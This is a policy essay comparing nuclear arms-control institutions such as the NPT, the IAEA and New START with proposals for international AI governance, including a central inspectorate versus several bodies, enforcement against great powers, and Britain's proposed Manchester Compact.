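Four of the nine nuclear-armed countries are outside the NPT or say they have left it. In 2025, India had an estimated 180 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50. The NPT does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, so the IAEA Board cannot find them in breach of it.

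The two largest nuclear arsenals no longer have treaty limits. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

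NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

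The treaty stays in force and still binds all its parties when a review conference ends without an agreed document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over one regional issue. The issue in 2015 was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. He thinks review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Following his advice might produce an agreed document, but it would not make the disputes easier to settle.

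### The complaint about disarmament

Many NPT members without nuclear weapons say they have kept their commitments under the treaty while the five nuclear-weapon states have not. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that governments must not only negotiate on disarmament, as Article VI requires, but also complete the negotiations. The five still have their weapons, and China's arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

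The nuclear-weapon states answer that the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since the 1980s, that Article VI has no deadline, and that they cannot disarm while their rivals threaten them. The first point is strong historically, but weaker now that New START has expired without a replacement.

The complaint about disarmament has had practical effects. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Brazil has long refused the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. But no country has left the NPT over disarmament. North Korea said it was leaving because of American threats.

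### Is the system failing?

Critics can point to North Korea, which broke the treaty's rules, left it and built bombs, and to Iran, which stayed in the treaty and was attacked while its nuclear plants were under safeguards. Another government might conclude that admitting inspectors is more dangerous than having a bomb. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the conflict had a "detrimental effect" on safeguards, according to the IAEA (2026). On this view, the IAEA is a poor model for AI because its findings matter only when the great powers already agree.

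The treaty's defenders answer that it still has 191 parties, counting North Korea. Only four countries have built their first bombs since it took effect, whereas Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 countries last year, during the crisis over Iran. Defenders also argue that it matters a great deal whether inspectors detect a violation. Iraq's programme remained hidden until a war exposed it, but the discrepancy in North Korea's declaration led to a freeze, and the investigation of Iran led to the 2015 deal.

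The defenders have the better case about inspection, because inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months and few governments disputed their main findings on Iran. The critics are right about enforcement. Diplomacy restrained both countries' programmes for several years, until one side abandoned the bargain or accused the other of cheating. The United States left the 2015 deal with Iran, for example, and more inspectors would not have prevented that.

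### When the strongest members break an AI agreement

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage supports an international inspectorate for AI. He argues that it would need access to large data centres and that almost everyone would have to trust its findings. He thinks the IAEA largely had both access and trust in Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He concludes that such a body might be necessary but would not be sufficient.

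An AI agreement would be harder to enforce than the NPT. The NPT's inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, and the permanent members of the Security Council are exempt from most of them. Limits on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China above all. Either could veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement.

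Wasil finds the same weakness in the ban on chemical weapons. In 2021 the organisation that oversees the ban suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. The United States has accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official investigation had followed by the time Wasil wrote. Snapback shows that voting rules can get around a veto, but they cannot make a great power carry out a penalty it rejects.

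The remaining penalty is that the other side stops complying too. If the illustrative payoffs in the undercutting table above are monthly and the agreement matters for two years, a government that cheats gains 1 a month until its rival notices, then loses 1 a month because both are lax. It gains 3 and loses 21 if the rival notices after three months, but if the rival takes 15 months, it gains 15 and loses only 9, so cheating leaves it better off.

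Fast detection can therefore deter even a country that nobody can punish, which is a strong reason to want inspectors. But this deterrence works only if the rival can still catch up. If a few weeks of cheating gave one country a lasting lead, retaliation would come too late. Brundage warns that breakout times in AI might be hours or even minutes for some dangerous changes, though he says nobody knows.

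Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspectorate could probably track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest thousand. It might also miss a company that had switched off an important safety feature to speed up its research.

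He thinks supply chains for AI chips are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. That gives governments leverage over most countries that break the rules, but much less over the United States, which Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on for their defence.

Wasil accepts that compliance will rise and fall with politics, so he sees an AI agreement as a way to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10 years, perhaps 50, and not as a permanent barrier. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal after less than three years. Because the deal was a political commitment, President Trump could leave without a vote in Congress or a notice period. A ratified AI treaty that required a year's notice of withdrawal would not stop a determined president, but it would give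 the other members time to respond before the limits ended.

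## One central AI agency or many overlapping bodies

Governments could put one agency in charge of an AI agreement, much as they put the IAEA in charge of nuclear inspections. They could instead divide the work among the UN's panel, WAICO, the network of national institutes and any other bodies they create. People who want one agency see fragmentation as a problem to fix. Others think a bad central agency would do more harm than several modest bodies.

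In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other treaties to address the question. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization governs most world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment. Two of their six criteria favour a central body, two favour several bodies, and two could go either way.

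### Power and cost favour one body

An organisation with sole charge of a subject has more political power over governments and other organisations than one that shares it. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided measures that restrict trade because they were wary of WTO rules. Environmental bodies have no such authority over one another. From 1987, for example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to chemicals called HFCs, although these are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

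The UN's AI panel can warn that protective measures are falling behind, but WAICO and the G20 are free to ignore it. The IAEA has more influence. When Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, they relied on the IAEA to check nuclear material, and the negotiators of the NPT and the 2015 Iran deal did the same.

A single body also costs less and makes it easier for small countries to take part. A small country that wanted a say on AI in 2026 had to send officials to New Delhi in February and to Geneva and Shanghai in July, and it probably had no seat in the G20 or the network of national institutes. Each organisation has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce. Nuclear diplomacy is easier to follow because the IAEA runs the meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and handles notices under the 1986 accident conventions. A government with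 two nuclear specialists can cover most of this work from one embassy in Vienna.

### Speed and ambition favour several

Central institutions take a long time to create. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 the next year. The UN's panel published its first findings in July 2026, eight years after the proposal. Cihon and colleagues expect slow negotiations when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

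The IAEA's founding treaty took effect less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. But the agency was slow to adapt after inspectors found Iraq's secret programme, and its board took six years to approve the Additional Protocol. It moved much faster after Chernobyl, when its members adopted the notification convention within five months and it took effect a month later. Slowness is therefore a stronger objection to creating a central agency than to relying on one that already exists.

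A central agency can also be brittle, meaning that it breaks or becomes useless when conditions change. Cihon and colleagues argue that separate bodies are safer because all of them would have to fail at once. That depends on how they divide the work. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of failing within ten years, independently of the others. If four bodies can each do the whole job, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%. If each has a different essential job, the chance that at least one job goes undone is 59%, compared with 20% for a single agency that does everything.

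The AI bodies mostly have different jobs, so they offer little of this protection. A serious break between the United States and China could also damage several of them at once.

The other criterion that favours several bodies is the trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules drive members away, so a text that everyone will sign usually asks for little. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal duties so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. In AI, more than 80 countries endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, while only the EU's 27 members adopted the law that allows it to fine frontier developers. Nuclear safety followed the same pattern when Switzerland's proposal for binding design rules failed in Vienna but the EU wrote similar rules into its own law.

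Separate agreements let powerful countries join some without accepting all of them. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal for three separate treaties on weapons testing, liability and limits on the use of weapons.

### Forum shopping and coordination

Governments engage in forum shopping when they move a subject to an organisation that suits them better, or found a new one. Rich countries used this tactic to get patents and copyright into the WTO's rules despite protests from poorer ones. Campaigners also used it when talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, working with some friendly governments to produce a separate ban, which most countries have joined.

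NIPP, an American defence think tank, describes WAICO as a parallel institution intended to challenge the British and American AI institutes. The United States also chooses among forums, working through the G20 and the network of AI institutes while opposing the UN's panel.

Nuclear history suggests that a new forum helps if it brings in the countries that matter. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included France, which had stayed outside the NPT, and it closed a gap in export rules. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has no nuclear-armed members and has not removed any weapons. By this test, WAICO could help a good deal with training and technical aid but do little for the safety of American models.

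Coordination can come from a central body or from separate bodies that adjust to one another. The WTO took decades to develop from an earlier trade agreement and many smaller ones. In AI, the national institutes have agreed on testing guidance without a central body directing them, but deadlines for reporting incidents still differ.

The treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents show how patchy such adjustment can be. The Paris and Vienna conventions covered separate groups of countries for 25 years. In 1988, two years after Chernobyl, governments signed a protocol that let victims in one group claim under the other's treaty. The protocol took effect in 1992. The United States, China and India have joined neither convention.

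Cihon and colleagues did not recommend a central agency in 2020. They warned that a badly designed one could block better efforts and be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They wanted researchers to first monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps. Six years later, the AI bodies contradict one another less than their rivalry suggests, mainly because few of their texts require anything. They cooperate a little, but none can enforce limits on dangerous uses of AI, which is the largest gap.

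### Managing the overlap

Klein and Patrick accept that fragmentation will continue and ask how to limit the damage. They advise governments to agree early on shared principles so that separate bodies work toward the same goals. They also want rivals to meet in some of the same forums, and they praise Britain for inviting China to the Bletchley summit in 2023. Binding rules could follow as organisations gradually adopt voluntary norms. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement between the major powers has left its rules extremely fragmented.

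Their plan depends on management, and in March 2024 they assigned much of that work to policymakers in the United States and other major powers. But the US government has since told an AI summit that it rejects global governance of AI.

### The case for an IAEA-like agency

Support for an IAEA-like agency has lasted longer than Klein and Patrick expected. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, still often refers to the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, according to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the agency as an example. Miles Brundage wants an international inspectorate, though he doubts it would be enough.

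Inspection is the task that benefits most from a single body. A developer would rather show its secrets to one team than to five, and rival inspectorates might reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre. If the United States trusted only its allies' inspectors and China trusted only WAICO's, neither set of findings would reassure both countries.

Supporters of a central AI agency generally do not want it to govern everything. *Governance of superintelligence*, the 2023 proposal by OpenAI's founders, covered only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power and left other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. An agency of that kind could be one member of a regime complex, as the IAEA is. Supporters therefore disagree with Klein and Patrick about whether the great powers would accept such an inspectorate soon. Klein and Patrick's doubts on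 that point have held up well.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Other critics think the nuclear comparison itself leads people to design the wrong institution. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the analogy is a flawed basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses in almost every kind of work. They prefer separate governance for each sector.

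A rule that suits software for reading X-rays makes little sense for software that plans bus routes, and no agency could know enough about both. An agency with authority over all AI would have to either write rules so general that they changed little or interfere with a vast number of harmless products.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the AI industry is decentralised and that nobody can contain a model after its open release. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the harm directly, whereas a company that releases a model may cause it through millions of users, some of whom want to hurt people. An agency that inspected only developers would miss much of what happens after release.

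The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval also makes the general-purpose argument, and repeats the familiar points that AI is hard to track, that companies lead its development and that there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. It also questions how much institutions contributed to nuclear restraint. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs regardless.

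Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Israel had probably built its first bomb before the NPT opened for signature, so the treaty could hardly have stopped it. The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's programme, but the 1981 strike destroyed a reactor, and Iraq's secret enrichment programme grew afterwards. The general point still matters for design, because the IAEA worked alongside alliances, export controls and sanctions, and an AI agency copied from it would not come with these.

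### What the comparison is still good for

Hatz replies that people can learn from nuclear history without copying its institutions. She reviewed 43 works and found that the comparison also supplied concepts, warnings and a wider range of options, none of which requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

Mutual assured destruction is the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because neither would survive the retaliation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it to AI, arguing that a country would hesitate to seek dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Another group combined models of an arms race and a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

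Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and noted that its security failed to keep out Soviet spies. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.

The wider options include ideas that now sound extreme, such as international control of the largest AI data centres. The Baruch Plan is a precedent for discussing such control.

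Hatz's review has a built-in bias, however. She included only works that set out to draw lessons from a nuclear case and left out those that discussed the analogy without studying one. The included works unsurprisingly found lessons, and the review cannot show that any government made better policy because of them.

People who look to the 1940s for a model of an international AI authority can also find a bad option there, a national crash programme. Gibbons criticises the habit of describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme of that kind to race for advanced AI, and the US energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

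### Splitting AI into narrower subjects

Cihon and colleagues had already considered the claim that AI is too varied to govern as one subject. They found it important but not fully convincing, because most countries have ministries for energy and the environment even though those subjects also have vague boundaries. They suggested that a central body could handle a smaller set of linked problems, such as AI weapons and cyber warfare, or govern AI hardware.

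IAEA safeguards concentrate on the few materials that could go into a bomb. They mostly ignore the use of radiation to treat cancer, sterilise insect pests and examine oil wells.

AI is harder to divide among specialized bodies than nuclear technology. A radioactive source used to treat cancer cannot become a nuclear bomb, but a model that plans a hospital's shifts might also be able to find flaws in a power grid's software. If governments set up one body for cyber attacks and another for biology, both would have to test the same models and might give developers conflicting instructions.

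Dividing the work by capability avoids some of this trouble. One body could oversee frontier models and the data centres that train them, while medical, banking and transport regulators oversaw the products that companies build on those models. That would answer most of Horowitz and Kahn's objection, since no agency would try to govern all AI. It would not help much with the problem Klyman and Piliero raise, because users can adapt an open-weight model after it leaves the developer's control.

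### Who has to take part

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorted global problems by whose effort decides the result. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it. AI governance includes tasks of both kinds, which need bodies with different memberships.

| Task | Who has to take part | Nuclear counterpart | Possible home for AI |
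|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | One good team, which most countries trust | UN committee on radiation, founded in 1955 | UN panel |
| Warn countries that an incident could harm them | Nearly all countries | 1986 notification convention | A new convention |
| Share skills and computing power | Suppliers and nearly all poorer countries | IAEA technical aid | UN fund, WAICO |
| Prevent military misunderstandings | The United States, China and other major military powers | 1963 hotline | American and Chinese incident channel |
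| Limit or inspect the largest training runs | Countries that can carry them out, and the suppliers of chips | IAEA inspections and the Nuclear Suppliers Group | A small inspectorate that can add members |
| Agree on test methods | Specialist government institutes | Joint reviews of reactor designs | Network of national institutes |
| Review laboratories and share lessons | Frontier developers | INPO and WANO | An association of developers with outside reviewers |
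| Set rules for products | National regulators in each sector | National nuclear regulators | Existing medical, banking and transport regulators |

The tasks for leading powers can start soonest because few governments have to agree. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. Adding 190 countries to those talks would slow them and do little to prevent an accidental war between the United States and China.

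Nearly every country needs to be part of a warning system, because an AI agent can break into a computer anywhere. The Australian government learned about the Medicare breach three months late, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped it.

A small group of countries can enforce limits on training only as long as few countries can build the most dangerous models. Suppose developers in two countries can build such a model, and each country independently has a 95% chance of preventing its release. The chance that both succeed is about 90%. If the cost of training falls until 20 countries can build one, the chance that all succeed drops to 36%. An inspectorate with a small membership would therefore need a procedure for admitting new countries before they became able to build these models.

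Companies and regulators can do the last three tasks without a treaty. They can share a testing method or a lesson from an accident even when their governments disagree on other issues. But a developer with a poor record could refuse to take part unless a law or an insurer required it. Klein and Patrick also expect some bodies to give companies and civil society groups formal membership alongside governments. That makes sense for technical standards, but less so for an inspectorate, where the companies would help to supervise themselves.

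### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an agreement that would cover several of these tasks. The Prime Minister's Office announced it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction.

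The G20 is a sensible place to discuss human oversight because the United States and China both belong to it. Its members include Japan, South Korea and the EU, so it covers most of the supply chain for advanced chips apart from Taiwan. It is less suitable for the other subjects. Most countries would need warnings of incidents and a share of the benefits, but they have no seat of their own in the G20. Independent checks are technical work that the network of national institutes could do better. Britain coordinates that network, but China is not a member of it.

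The G20 also faces a trade-off between how many countries agree and how much they agree to. Its innovation ministers agreed on a text in September largely because it required so little, and President Trump has since promised to oppose "globalist regulation" of AI. He is unlikely to accept compulsory outside checks on American companies. Disclosure of incidents is more likely to win support, since the United States and China have already agreed to a version of it with each other. G20 members could promise to warn any government affected by an incident, including those outside the group.

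Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September, but under Burnham's plan Britain would first ask other governments to endorse independent checks on AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home should come first because it is both harder and more urgent. Nuclear history gives them some support, since the United States passed its first atomic energy law in 1946, 11 years before the IAEA existed.
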